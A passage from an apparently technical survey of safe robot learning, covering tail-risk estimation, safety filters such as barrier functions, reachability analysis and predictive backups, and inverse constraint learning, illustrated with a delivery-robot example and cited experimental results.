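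A tail is also hard to estimate, because most runs contain no information about it. If the robot practises the middle route in batches of 100 trips, 67% of the batches contain no collision and give an estimated CVaR of 14 seconds. One collision raises the estimate to 134 seconds. The true value is 62 seconds, and no single batch gives an estimate close to it. The demonstrators' tail is no easier to measure. If none of their 100 trips ended in a collision, their worst five would all be collision-free trips on the long route, and their CVaR would appear to be 20 seconds, a standard that no route can meet.

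Lacotte and colleagues used 100 demonstrations per task for this reason, more than Ho and Ermon's method usually needs. Groom and colleagues could not train a CVaR policy for picking up the cube and had to use a different risk measure. In their navigation task, performance collapsed when they set the tail share below 5%. They suspect noisy estimates were the cause, which is plausible because their network describes the range of outcomes with 200 values, so the worst 5% is only ten of them.

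*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a generative model of the policy's runs and steers the model towards runs with low reward, so that the policy can practise on its own worst cases without waiting for them to occur by chance. The model must still learn what a disaster looks like, which is difficult if the data contain none.

The delivery robot's engineer can more simply calculate the tail from each route's estimated risk, as in the table at the start of this section.

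## Placing a safety filter over the learned policy

A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors and checks each action before the robot takes it, letting allowed actions through and replacing the others. Training under a limit, or with extra weight on disasters, changes how often a policy acts dangerously but does not check individual actions as the robot runs. The filter can work over any policy, including a perfect clone of reckless demonstrators, because the check does not depend on how the policy learned to act.

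### The nearest allowed action

Most filters change the policy's proposal as little as they can. If the policy proposes action a in state s, the filter solves

$$a_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{\tilde a}\; \lVert \tilde a - a \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tilde a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s),$$

where $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ is the set of actions allowed in that state. This is a projection. The filter moves the proposal to the nearest point of the allowed set, and leaves it alone if it is already inside. Cao and Borrelli's filter works the same way, but they use it mainly to correct the policy during training, whereas here it stays on while the robot works.

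The difficult part is deciding which actions to allow. The filter has to rule out more than the actions that break the constraint immediately, because a cart heading for an edge at full speed may already be unable to stop before reaching it. The filter therefore needs the safe set, which contains every state from which the robot can keep satisfying the constraint from then on. An action is allowed if it keeps the robot in that set. Engineers have three main ways of finding such actions.

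### Barrier functions

A filter can use the rule that Vishwakarma and colleagues built into training, in which a barrier function h measures the robot's margin and a smaller margin has to shrink more slowly. For a robot that moves continuously, the rule is

$$\dot h(s, \tilde a) \ge -\alpha\, h(s),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which h changes under the action and α is a positive number, the gain.

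Suppose a cart must stay at least 0.5 m from an edge. Let x be its distance from the edge in metres and u its velocity, negative when it moves towards the edge. With h = x − 0.5 and a gain of 1 per second, the filter requires u ≥ −h. At x = 0.8 m, h is 0.3 m, so if the policy proposes −0.8 m/s, the filter changes it to −0.3 m/s. If the policy keeps proposing −0.8 m/s, the cart is 0.61 m from the edge after one second and 0.515 m after three, and it keeps approaching 0.5 m without reaching it.

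The gain sets how early the filter intervenes. At 1 per second, the filter starts to slow this cart at 1.3 m, and the cart never has to brake harder than 0.8 m/s². At 10 per second, the filter does nothing until 0.58 m, and the cart then has to brake at 8 m/s². A high gain interferes less with the policy, but it only works if the machine can brake hard enough.

Huang and colleagues write the filter as a quadratic program, an optimisation problem that a computer can solve within milliseconds. This is possible when the action enters the robot's equations of motion linearly, as the cart's velocity does.

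*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) lists the conditions for the guarantee. The hazard must stay still. The filter must have the robot's exact state and the objects' exact shapes. The robot must start inside the safe set, carry out commands continuously and as modelled, and always have an allowed action available.

When the first condition fails, the cart can get too close to the edge. Suppose the edge is the front of a trolley that approaches at 0.2 m/s while the policy keeps pushing forward. Under the rule u ≥ −h, the cart doesn't have to back away at 0.2 m/s until h has fallen to −0.2, so it settles 0.3 m from the trolley. Changing the rule to u ≥ 0.2 − h restores the half-metre gap, but the filter then needs a measurement of the trolley's speed.

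### Reachability analysis

The cart in that example could change its velocity instantly. Suppose instead that it can brake at no more than 1 m/s². At 0.8 m/s it needs 0.32 m to stop. If the edge comes into view when the cart is 0.8 m away and moving at that speed, the cart will stop 0.48 m from the edge. When the edge comes into view, the cart still has a margin of 0.3 m, but it has already left the safe set.

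Reachability analysis calculates the safe set from the machine's dynamics. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, give the standard equation:

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\; \max_{a} V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

Here ℓ(s) is the current margin (x − 0.5 for the cart) and f(s, a) is the next state. V(s) is the smallest margin the robot will have from now on if it acts as safely as possible. For the cart moving towards the edge at speed v, V is x − 0.5 − v²/2, which is −0.02 in the example. The safe set consists of all states where V is zero or more. Any larger set would include states from which the robot can't avoid violating the constraint.

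A simple filter of this kind lets the policy act freely until V is close to zero, then switches to a safety controller that brakes as hard as it can. V can also serve as a barrier function, which gives gentler corrections.

The guarantee requires an accurate model of the dynamics, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 values for each variable, the cart's position and speed give a grid of 10,000 points. A seven-joint arm has 14 variables, so its grid would have 10²⁸ points. Engineers approximate V with neural networks for such machines, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that these approximations have no formal guarantees.

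### Predictive filters with a backup plan

At each step, a predictive filter searches for a short plan instead of calculating the whole safe set. The plan must start with an action as close as possible to the policy's proposal, obey the rule throughout, and end in a state where the robot can remain safely, such as standing still. If the filter finds one, the robot takes the first action and the filter stores the rest. Otherwise, the robot continues with the last stored plan.

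Suppose the filter checks the cart every 0.1 seconds. The cart is 0.92 m from the edge, moving toward it at 0.8 m/s, and the policy proposes holding that speed. After 0.1 s the cart would be at 0.84 m, and full braking from there would stop it at 0.52 m. The filter accepts the action and stores the braking plan. At the next check, holding speed for another 0.1 s before braking would stop the cart at 0.44 m. The filter rejects this, and the cart brakes as planned, stopping at 0.52 m.

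The robot stays safe if it starts with a valid plan, because from then on it always has a plan that the filter has already checked. This depends on the accuracy of the model behind the plan, including its assumptions about brakes and how other things move. The plan must also end in a state that is safe indefinitely. Standing still is usually safe for a cart, but not for a delivery robot halfway across a road.

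### When the filter blocks the only route the policy has learned

None of these guarantees ensures that the cart reaches its destination. If the destination lies beyond the edge and the policy has learned only the direct route, the policy proposes −0.8 m/s at every step. The filter cuts this to almost zero, so the cart stays at the half-metre mark indefinitely, obeying the rule but never finishing the task.

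Suppose the delivery robot's engineer puts a filter over the plain imitator to keep the robot off the short route, which the imitator takes on 70% of trips. The robot then never arrives on up to 70% of trips. The collision rate over all trips falls from 1.49% to 0.09%, mostly because the robot stops on so many trips instead of finishing them.

How many robots stall depends on where the filter stops them. If it stops a robot where the routes split, a policy that draws a new route each time one is blocked will soon draw the middle or long route, and every parcel arrives. Drawing again does not help a robot stopped two metres down the short route, because every recording from that position continues along it.

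A filter that replaces a forbidden heading with the nearest permitted one keeps every robot moving, but like Cao and Borrelli's squared-error loss, it ignores travel time. The average trip takes 14.6 seconds if the nearest permitted heading belongs to the middle route and 18.8 seconds if it belongs to the long route.

Even when the robot keeps moving, the filter can take it somewhere that no demonstration covers, where the policy's next proposal may be useless. Geiger and Straehle describe the same problem in their analysis of safety layers added only after training.

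Huang and colleagues measured the effect on a real robot arm. They trained two vision-language-action models on 50 ordinary demonstrations of each of two tasks, then on 150 more of varying kinds. In every test, an obstacle blocked the direct path. The table shows the share of 20 trials in which the robot finished the task without a collision, with the range across the two models.

| Extra demonstrations | Filter | Sponge into basket | Close a drawer |
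|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Off | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary | On | 5–40% | 5–40% |
| Varied paths, no obstacle in the way | On | 65–75% | 70–75% |
| Several ways round an obstacle | On | 75% | 90% |

The filter prevented every collision, but a policy trained on ordinary demonstrations often could not continue the task after the filter intervened. On the drawer task, one model closed the drawer in 45% of trials without the filter, hitting the obstacle each time, and in 5% with the filter.

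The varied demonstrations included curved paths and paths shifted to the left or right, so the training data covered the places where the filter later pushed the policy. The demonstrators did not need to foresee the obstacle. The benefit also transferred between tasks. A model that learned ways around an obstacle from the sponge task, but saw only ordinary demonstrations of the drawer task, closed the drawer safely in 65% of trials, compared with 5% when the demonstrations for both tasks were ordinary.

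Policies trained on these demonstrations still needed the filter. With it switched off, the sponge policies trained on varied paths avoided collisions in 80% of trials with familiar obstacles and 50% with unfamiliar ones. The policies trained to go around obstacles avoided collisions in 65% and 35% of trials, respectively.

Huang and colleagues also prove that adding demonstrations brings the training data closer to what the robot meets under the filter, provided the new demonstrations are closer to it than the old ones. This follows almost directly from the definitions, and an engineer can't use it to identify in advance which demonstrations qualify. The choice is fairly clear for the delivery robot, though, since more runs along the short route would not help, while runs that join the middle route from awkward positions probably would.

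### Braking along the path the policy planned

A filter can also avoid unfamiliar places by never leaving the policy's intended path. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, built such a filter for diffusion policies. These are networks that produce a short sequence of movements by starting from random noise and refining it step by step. The filter works as follows:

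1. It turns the policy's sequence of movements into one smooth trajectory that the arm can follow.
2. It calculates every place the arm could occupy if it followed the trajectory a little further and then braked.
3. It calculates every place a nearby person or object could occupy in the same time, given limits on speed and acceleration.
4. If the two regions do not overlap, the arm continues. If they do, it brakes along its own path, using the last stopping motion that passed the check.

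The safety filter combines forward reachability analysis with a backup plan. Its guarantee requires bounds on the measurement error, on the speed and acceleration of people and objects, and on how far the arm strays from its trajectory. The arm can slow down briefly and then continue. Römer and colleagues left velocity out of the policy's inputs, so the inputs don't differ between a slow robot and a fast one.

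On a real arm that sorted blocks beside a person, the method completed 80% of 30 trials, while a barrier function filter completed 43%. The barrier pushed the arm away from the person and into positions the demonstrations had not covered. Across all the real tasks, which included taking a block from a moving hand and putting a fork into the mouth of a printed face, the success rate was 79% without the filter and 80% with it.

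Without the filter, no run satisfied the safety condition throughout, and the arm violated it 56% of the time. The condition is strict, since the arm can violate it by moving when contact is possible, even if none occurs. In the feeding task, the condition allowed contact only at kinetic energies up to 0.001 joules.

In simulation, part of the drop in success seems to come from the new trajectory planner rather than the safety check. On three standard tasks, the policy succeeded 91% of the time with an ordinary controller and 70% of the time with the planner and no safety check. Adding the check left the success rate almost unchanged, at 69% to 72% depending on the safety condition. With the barrier filter, the policy succeeded 4% of the time.

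Other designs change how the diffusion policy generates its movements. Some add a penalty that steers the refinement away from danger, but this does not guarantee safety. Others project each intermediate result onto the safe set, which Römer and colleagues consider too slow for real-time use on complex robots. The reachability-based filter of Jung and colleagues keeps a stopping motion close to the planned motion, but it handles only static constraints and noticeably lowers task performance.

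Braking along the path works when the obstruction moves away, so it would suit the delivery robot when a pedestrian crosses the yard. It can't enforce the ban on the short route, because a robot that brakes along a forbidden path is still on it. Römer and colleagues leave static obstacles to future work.

### Filters over vision-language-action models

Vision-language-action models are not guaranteed to avoid knocking things over, and several groups have added safety filters without retraining the models. Three of these groups tested their filters on π0.5 in versions of SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks with an obstacle near the target or in the way.

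*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses moving obstacles. Earlier filters used a separate model to identify which object to avoid, but it was so slow that they could run it only once, at the start. Park and colleagues found that a single attention head, a component that weighs parts of the image against each other, reliably points to the object the policy is reaching for. Their filter treats everything else as an obstacle and updates the positions 20 times a second. If the head doesn't clearly favour one object, the filter avoids them all.

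Agarwal's filter covers more of the arm. It surrounds the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and keeps them away from one hazard, which it tracks in the camera images.

*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) protects the whole arm and whatever it is holding. Its filter maps occupied space and solves Poisson's equation over the free space to get a barrier function, which is zero at obstacle surfaces and rises smoothly away from them. The filter then applies the barrier rule at hundreds of points on the arm.

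| Filter | Obstacles | Collisions, filter off → on | Task success, off → on | Success without collision, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Moving | 76% → 27% | 69% → 69% | 21% → 56% |
| Agarwal | Mostly moving | 66% → 27% | 63% → 61% | 29% → 50% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Static | 77% → 9% | 49% → 56% | 18% → 52% |

The first row averages four groups of tasks. The rows aren't directly comparable, because the studies count collisions differently. Agarwal, for example, counts any episode in which the hazard moves by more than a millimetre, even if the arm never touched it. Agarwal also tried the filter on a small physical arm, which touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without.

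With each of the three filters, the policy finished without a collision only about half the time, and stricter protection did not raise that figure. Wilkinson and colleagues compared their filter with an earlier one that guards only the gripper. The policy had a third as many collisions with their filter but finished tasks more often with the earlier one, and the rates of success without a collision were almost equal.

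Filtering can also turn one kind of failure into another. In Agarwal's tests with a static hazard, the share of episodes that ended unfinished but without a collision rose from 1.5% to 21.9%. Total failures fell slightly, from 40% to 38%, so without the filter, many of these episodes would probably have knocked something over and failed anyway. The filter did more harm in one group of tasks that Wilkinson and colleagues ran, where overall success fell from 50% to 39%. The policy sometimes reached for an object that the filter blocked it from touching, or needed a long detour that it could not plan. In other tasks, the filter raised success by preventing collisions that would have ended the attempt.

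The filters also differ in what they do when no allowed action exists. Park and colleagues' robot makes an emergency stop. Agarwal's implementation carries out the policy's original action and logs it, so the filter gives no protection in these cases. Engineers should check how a filter handles this situation before relying on it.

A collision filter could bring the delivery robot's short route within the operator's 0.5% risk limit. The route's risk is 2%, so the filter would have to prevent at least three in four collisions. Wilkinson and colleagues' filter prevented almost nine in ten and Agarwal's fewer than six in ten, but both were tested on robot arms that collided most of the time, so neither figure carries over to the delivery robot. The operator would need to re-estimate the route's risk with the filter running.

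### Errors in what the robot perceives

A filter's safety guarantee depends on the accuracy of the robot's sensors. If the cart's sensor overstates the distance to the edge by 0.1 m, the filter will let the cart get as close as 0.4 m, even though the computed margin never falls below zero. If the engineer knows that the error never exceeds 0.1 m, setting h = x − 0.6 restores the guarantee, but the cart then stops 0.1 m earlier.

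Agarwal measured how much protection each stage of perception loses, using a hazard that slid 300 mm during the episode.

| What the filter had to work with | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|
| No filter | 46.0% |
| Hazard's position fixed at the start | 30.3% |
| Camera estimate, updated by tracking | 22.4% |
| Camera estimate of the shape, true motion | 20.2% |
| Exact shape and motion | 18.4% |

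Better perception helps, but 18% of episodes had a collision even with perfect information, so other conditions of the guarantee must have failed. The filter applies its corrections at intervals, approximates how the arm's links move, and leaves the elbow and upper arm unprotected. In a separate test with a frozen estimate, moving the hazard by 25 mm reduced the filter's benefit by 18%, and moving it by 50 mm reduced the benefit by 72%.

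A worse error occurred in 6 of 624 episodes, when the model that names the hazard produced a plausible but wrong phrase and the filter guarded a different object. The overall collision rate was the same as when the filter had the correct name, so only a check of individual episodes would reveal the error.

Wilkinson and colleagues found that collisions still occurred with noiseless simulated sensors, because cameras do not detect hidden obstacles and a held object can slip in the gripper. They also had to remove the arm from its own map, since the filter would otherwise treat the arm as an obstacle and try to move it away from itself.

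### Rules about meaning

Some rules depend first on what the objects are and only then on the distance between them. For example, "keep liquids away from electronics" applies to a full cup near a laptop but not to an empty one. Park and colleagues point to earlier work by Brunke and colleagues, who enforce such semantic constraints with barrier functions.

To enforce such a rule, a vision or language model first identifies the cup, its contents and the laptop, and the filter then applies an ordinary barrier function, h. If the cup must stay 0.2 m from the laptop, h is the distance between them in metres minus 0.2. Suppose the robot picks up a full cup standing 0.05 m from the laptop. The rule is already broken, with h = −0.15, and a filter with a gain of 1 per second requires the cup to move away at 0.15 m/s or more. A barrier function can therefore bring the robot back into the safe set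 as well as keep it there. However, if the model mistakes the full cup for an empty one, the filter never applies the rule, and a larger distance margin does not help.

Which rules apply also depends on the setting, so a person who knows the setting has to decide. Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026), in *To Do or Not to Do*, give the example of a spill, which can be a serious hazard in an older person's home and a minor one in a factory.

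Other rules are easy to recognise when broken but hard to write as a formula. Nakamura and colleagues had an arm lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. Their policy had learned from both safe and unsafe demonstrations, so it sometimes grasped the bag in a way that emptied it. The filter works on a latent state, a compressed description of the camera images, and the engineer builds it in stages:

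1. A world model learns to predict how the latent state changes with the robot's actions.
2. People label images as spilled or not spilled, and a network learns a margin function from the labels.
3. A reinforcement learner practises inside the world model and estimates V, the smallest future margin under the safest behaviour, along with a safety policy that follows that behaviour.
4. When the robot runs, the filter samples thousands of possible actions, keeps those that satisfy the barrier rule, and picks the one closest to the policy's proposal. If none qualifies, the safety policy takes over.

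The labels cause a difficulty at stage 2, because a network trained to separate two classes gives nearly the same score to everything on the safe side. For the cart, this would be like a margin of 1 at every distance beyond 0.5 m, whether 0.51 m or 5 m. The filter would get no warning of danger until the last moment and could not tell a slightly risky action from a safe one. Nakamura and colleagues add a training term that makes the margin change gradually between spilled and unspilled images, using the same labels. They also include the policy's own runs in the practice data, because a learner trained only on cautious actions estimates the danger of ordinary ones badly.

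They ran 20 trials from each of three starting positions.

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted without a spill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switches to the safety policy near danger | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier, margin from a plain classifier | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier, smooth margin | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The switching filter and the plain-classifier barrier replaced the spills with stalls and lifted the bag no more often than the unfiltered policy. The smooth barrier steered the arm to a safe grasp, which the policy could then complete because it had learned safe grasps too. The smooth barrier's stalls all came from one starting position, where it sometimes pushed the arm into situations the policy had not learned. There is no formal safety guarantee, since the latent state, the world model and V are all learned.

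### Keeping the policy close to its training data

Several methods define safety by the demonstrations instead of a written rule. They assume that the places demonstrators visited are safe, and they keep the robot near those places. This appeals to engineers who have no formula for the danger, and it keeps the policy where it is most reliable.

*Constraint Estimation and Derivative-Free Recovery for Robot Learning from Demonstrations* (Lee, Laskey and colleagues, 2018) fits a boundary around the demonstrators' states at each time step. A function g is positive inside the boundary and falls to zero at its edge. While g is large compared with the next planned movement, the robot follows its policy. Otherwise it makes a small random movement, observes whether g rose or fell, and steps in whichever direction raises g. The steps shrink towards zero near the edge, so in the worst case the robot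 halts.

The proof that the robot never breaks the constraint assumes that each movement changes the state by at most a fixed multiple of the movement's size. It also assumes that the whole region inside the boundary is safe, which relies on the demonstrators never having broken the constraint.

In one test, a surgical robot followed a line on gauze that moved unpredictably. The method cut the share of runs that strayed more than 4 mm from 76% to 12%. Completed runs rose from 24% to 52%, and the remaining 36% halted. In a simulated pushing task, collisions fell by 83%, but the robot completed the task only 65% as often as without the method.

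Ahmed and colleagues have a more recent version for policies that work from camera images. Their safe set contains the positions from which the target is in view and the image resembles the training images. When the robot approaches the boundary, a filter changes its action as little as possible to keep it inside. On a real arm that sorted sweets, the success rate rose from 50–70% to 82–87%.

Their definition treats a region as safe if the policy achieves its highest success rate from within it. This is a useful measure of reliability, but a policy can reliably do something forbidden. Their set also includes some basic limits, such as clearance above the table, but the demonstrations determine most of its shape.

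Neither method would protect the delivery robot if the engineer used all 100 recordings. The short route would be the most familiar region, so either method would steer the robot back towards it when it began to drift off. The boundary can also exclude the careful demonstrators. Lee and colleagues let their estimator treat about 5% of the recorded states as outliers. If the engineer set that share at 10%, the estimator could discard the ten runs along the long route, the least risky of the three.

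If the engineer fits the boundary to the 30 compliant runs alone, the robot avoids the short route because those runs don't cover it. But it also avoids every other place they don't cover, including a harmless detour round a parked van. A filter that enforces the written rule is instead too permissive, because it allows any place that satisfies the rule, even where the policy has not learned how to act.

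The two kinds of check work well together if the engineer uses them differently. The written rule should be a hard constraint that overrides the policy. Unfamiliarity should make the robot slow down, choose a more familiar permitted action if there is one, or call a person. At the entrance to the short route, where the rule and the demonstrations conflict, the robot has to obey the rule. It can still deliver the parcel because 20 of the recordings show the middle route.

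## Inferring safety constraints that nobody wrote down

A filter that enforces a written rule protects only against the dangers that someone thought to write down. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, give the example of a friend making toast in your kitchen. You would not think to ask the friend not to break your plates, and you would be surprised if it happened. A household robot needs that rule, but its owner can easily forget to state it. Inverse constraint learning tries to recover such unstated rules from demonstrations.

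The method usually starts from a reward the engineer already knows, such as saving time. If good demonstrators never take a route with a higher reward, that route probably violates a constraint. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two bridges. The lower bridge is the quicker way to the goal, but a lion occupies it in the real world and not in the simulator where the robot trains. A robot trained on the reward alone crosses the lower bridge. The only evidence of the lion in the data is that the demonstrator took the longer route.

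### The prohibition that best explains the detours

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this reasoning into a probability calculation. They assume that demonstrators usually, but not always, choose runs with a high reward. For a set of prohibitions C, the probability of a run τ that breaks none of them is

$$P(\tau \mid C) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau)}}{Z(C)},$$

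and the probability of any other run is zero. R(τ) is the run's total reward, and β measures how reliably the demonstrators pick the better option. Z(C) adds up $e^{\beta R}$ over all the runs that C permits. Each new prohibition removes runs from that sum, so Z(C) shrinks and the remaining runs become more likely. The best explanation of the recordings is therefore the prohibition that removes the most probability without removing any run that a demonstrator made.

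Suppose the delivery robot's reward is minus the number of seconds a trip takes, and β is 0.25 per second. With no prohibitions, the model describes these demonstrators well. It predicts that people take the short, middle and long routes on 69%, 25% and 6% of trips, and the actual shares are 70%, 20% and 10%.

Suppose the engineer gives the learner only the 30 compliant trips. If all three routes were open, the chance that all 30 trips avoided the short route would be 0.31³⁰, or less than one in a thousand trillion, so the learner infers that something forbids that route. Three trips would be much weaker evidence, since the chance that all three avoided it by luck is 3%.

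With all 100 trips, the learner can't forbid anything, because people used every route and forbidding a route that appears in the data gives the recordings a probability of zero. If the checker that sorted the runs let even one short-route trip through with the 30 compliant ones, the inference would find no constraint. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, and they leave a softer version to future work.

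The engineer also learns little new from the inference on the 30 trips, because the engineer selected those trips by checking them against the operator's limit and the learner has only rediscovered that criterion. The inferred constraint bans one route and omits the 0.5% figure, so it would not help the robot judge a new route.

Real tasks have too many runs to list, so Scobee and Sastry build up the set of prohibitions one at a time:

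1. Predict how demonstrators would behave under the prohibitions found so far.
2. For each candidate, which is a single state, action or feature of the environment, calculate the share of predicted runs that would include it.
3. Prohibit the candidate with the largest share that no demonstration includes.
4. Stop when a further prohibition would barely bring the predictions closer to the recordings.

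After two prohibitions, this greedy procedure is guaranteed to have removed at least 75% as much probability as the best possible pair would, and the figure never falls below 63% however many prohibitions it adds. The stopping rule matters because the set that fits the recordings best always forbids everything the demonstrators did not do. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another way to prevent this, by subtracting a penalty for the size of the set.

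Scobee and Sastry tested the procedure on 100 simulated runs through a 9-by-9 grid. It found prohibited squares, actions and features, but missed a ban on one diagonal move that led away from the goal, because the simulated agent had no reason to make that move even if it were allowed. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a lax stopping rule, the procedure added many false prohibitions. Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The procedure detected the obstacle, but also prohibited three squares of open floor.

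The missed diagonal move is an example of a general weakness. Demonstrations reveal a prohibition only if the demonstrators gave up an otherwise better option to obey it. Suppose the yard has a fourth route that takes 60 seconds and is very dangerous. Nobody takes it because it is slow, so the recordings contain no evidence of the danger. The robot might then choose it when the other routes are closed.

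### Replacing the list with a neural network

A list of candidates becomes unmanageable when a robot's state consists of dozens of continuous measurements. Anwar and colleagues replace it with a network $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$ that outputs a number near 1 for permitted state–action pairs and near 0 for prohibited ones. The value for a whole run, $\zeta_\theta(\tau)$, is the product over its steps. Training follows the gradient of the same likelihood,

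$$g = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{demonstrations}} \nabla_\theta \log \zeta_\theta(\tau) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{learner's runs}} \nabla_\theta \log \zeta_\theta(\tau),$$

where θ stands for the network's parameters and the learner's runs come from the best policy under the current constraint. The first term raises ζ on what the demonstrators did, and the second lowers it on what the learner does.

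With only the 30 compliant trips as data, the short route appears in 69% of the learner's runs and in none of the demonstrations, so its ζ falls. With all 100 trips, the demonstrators' route shares (70%, 20% and 10%) nearly match the learner's (69%, 25% and 6%), so ζ hardly changes.

Training alternates between a constrained learner and ζ. The learner trains under the current ζ, with a Lagrange multiplier on the cost 1 − ζ. The network then updates ζ several times using the learner's runs, stopping when the best policy would have changed too much for those runs to be representative. An extra term pulls ζ towards 1 so that the network prohibits no more than necessary.

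In one test, an agent could earn reward by driving around a track or by stepping back and forth on a bonus tile, which earned more. The demonstrator drove around the track, and the agent learned to do the same. In two other tests, a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated runner learned to stay out of a region behind them, which they would otherwise have entered because moving backwards is easier.

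Anwar and colleagues then gave the four-legged robot's constraint to a simple point-shaped robot and to a copy of the original with two disabled legs. Both learned to perform as well as an expert that knew the true constraint. Constraints from two simpler methods also kept the new robots out of the region, but they prohibited too much, so the robots earned less reward than an agent that ignored the constraint. One of these simpler methods had looked just as good on the original task, which is a good reason to test a learned constraint on a new one.

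The formula behind both methods holds exactly only when the outcome of each action is certain, but collisions happen by chance. If one of the 20 trips along the middle route ended in a collision, the recordings would include the state "in collision", and the learner would have to treat that state as permitted. A constraint on the average avoids this by allowing some violations, but someone has to decide how much to allow. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) infers constraints of this kind, and its tests include recorded highway traffic.

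### A game against the constraint

Kim and colleagues allow average constraints and treat the problem as a game between two players. Let J(π, f) be the expected total of a quantity f over a run of policy π, let r be the known reward, and let $\mathcal{F}$ be a set of candidate costs. The learner solves

$$\min_{\pi} \; J(\pi_E, r) - J(\pi, r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{c \in \mathcal{F}} \big[J(\pi, c) - J(\pi_E, c)\big] \le 0,$$

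where $\pi_E$ is the demonstrators' policy. It earns as much reward as it can while being no more dangerous than the demonstrators under any candidate cost. In each round, the constraint player picks the cost that makes the learner's past policies look worst in comparison with the demonstrators. The policy player then finds the best policy under that cost, using the demonstrators' own total as the limit.

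Kim and colleagues prove that at least one of the costs found this way yields a policy that earns at least as much reward as the demonstrators. The policy's true cost exceeds theirs by at most an amount that shrinks towards zero with more rounds. The demonstrators do not have to be optimal, and in a test with noisy demonstrators, the learner earned more reward than they did and was just as safe.

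The demonstrators set the limit here, as in the method of Shao and colleagues, so reckless demonstrators cause the same problem. If collisions are the only candidate cost for the delivery robot, the fastest policy that stays within the demonstrators' 1.49% collision rate takes the short route on 68% of trips and the middle route on the rest. Its trips average 11.3 seconds, half a second less than the demonstrators' trips.

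Demonstrations of a single task can also lead to too many prohibitions. The learner explores widely, while the demonstrators visit only the places their task requires, so the constraint player can tell them apart by forbidding everywhere the demonstrators did not go. Kim and colleagues therefore pool demonstrations of several tasks that have the same constraint but different rewards. A corner of the yard that is out of the way for one delivery may be on the best path for another.

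The test was a maze that a four-legged robot had to cross to reach ten different goals. The robot could pass through the walls at a cost of one unit per step. A constraint learned from demonstrations of a single task contained false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten separate constraints and averaging them did not work either. A single constraint that had to fit all ten tasks approximately reproduced the maze.

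The pooled version considers only candidate constraints that the demonstrators already satisfy. Because the data include 70 short-route trips, it would not consider a ban on the short route.

### Several rules can fit the same recordings

Even when demonstrators always obey a safety rule, their demonstrations rarely identify it uniquely. Chou and colleagues tested this in a 5-by-5 grid where each square is either safe or unsafe, which gives 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible maps. Their method lists the paths that would have scored better on the demonstrator's objective than the one taken, and requires each to cross at least one unsafe square. Four demonstrations alone left 256 possible maps, and adding the better-scoring paths reduced this to three. Further demonstrations can't separate those three, because no task in the grid has a better-scoring path that crosses only one of the two squares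 still in doubt.

They also prove that a learner can be certain only about the outer edge of an unsafe region, one step deep. Any path that goes deeper must cross that edge, so the edge being unsafe is enough to explain why nobody took the path.

Recovering a cost function exactly is much harder. Kim and colleagues argue that the engineer would need as many independent optimal demonstrators as there are state–action pairs, and each would have to be right at the limit. The grid that Scobee and Sastry used has 81 squares and eight moves, so it would require 648 demonstrators. Kim and colleagues consider exact recovery the wrong goal, since the constraint only has to be right where a reward might lead the robot. If new tasks resemble the old ones, the number of tasks needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints.

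Careless demonstrators weaken the inference differently from reckless ones. Chou and colleagues let the engineer specify how far a demonstrator may fall short of the best permitted path, and they treat a path better than the demonstrated one as unsafe only if that allowance can't explain why the demonstrator didn't take it. The delivery robot's ten trips along the long route took 43% longer than the middle route, so the engineer has to allow at least that much. With a 43% allowance, a 20-second trip means the best permitted route takes at least 14 seconds, so the learner still forbids the 10-second route. If the demonstrators might take twice as long as necessary, the learner can no longer infer anything.

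The engineer can also mistake a preference for a prohibition. The 30 compliant trips look the same whether a rule bans the short route or the drivers just dislike collisions. A driver who treats a collision as 300 seconds of delay would choose the middle route without any rule, because its expected total is 15.2 seconds and the short route's is 16. If the yard were repaved and the short route took 5 seconds, its expected total would fall to 11 and that driver would switch to it, while a driver following a rule would not.

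Chou and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by assuming that the engineer knows the demonstrators' reward exactly. But if the stated reward leaves out anything, such as a dislike of bumpy ground, their method will infer a constraint instead.

Lindner and colleagues prove that even if the demonstrators' rewards are known, there may be no single penalty that expresses the unknown rule for all of them. Suppose two couriers obey the same 0.5% average limit, and the second values time twice as much as the first. Both do best by taking the short route on one trip in sixteen. By the earlier calculation, that mixture is optimal for the first courier only if the penalty is 250 points per collision, and for the second only if it is 500, so no single penalty works for both. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem because their method scales the shared cost separately for each task.

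### The failure itself or the point of no return

An inferred constraint often covers more than the accident the demonstrators were avoiding. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that, under idealised conditions, inverse constraint learning recovers every state from which failure is inevitable. Control engineers call this region the backward reachable tube, and everything outside it the safe set.

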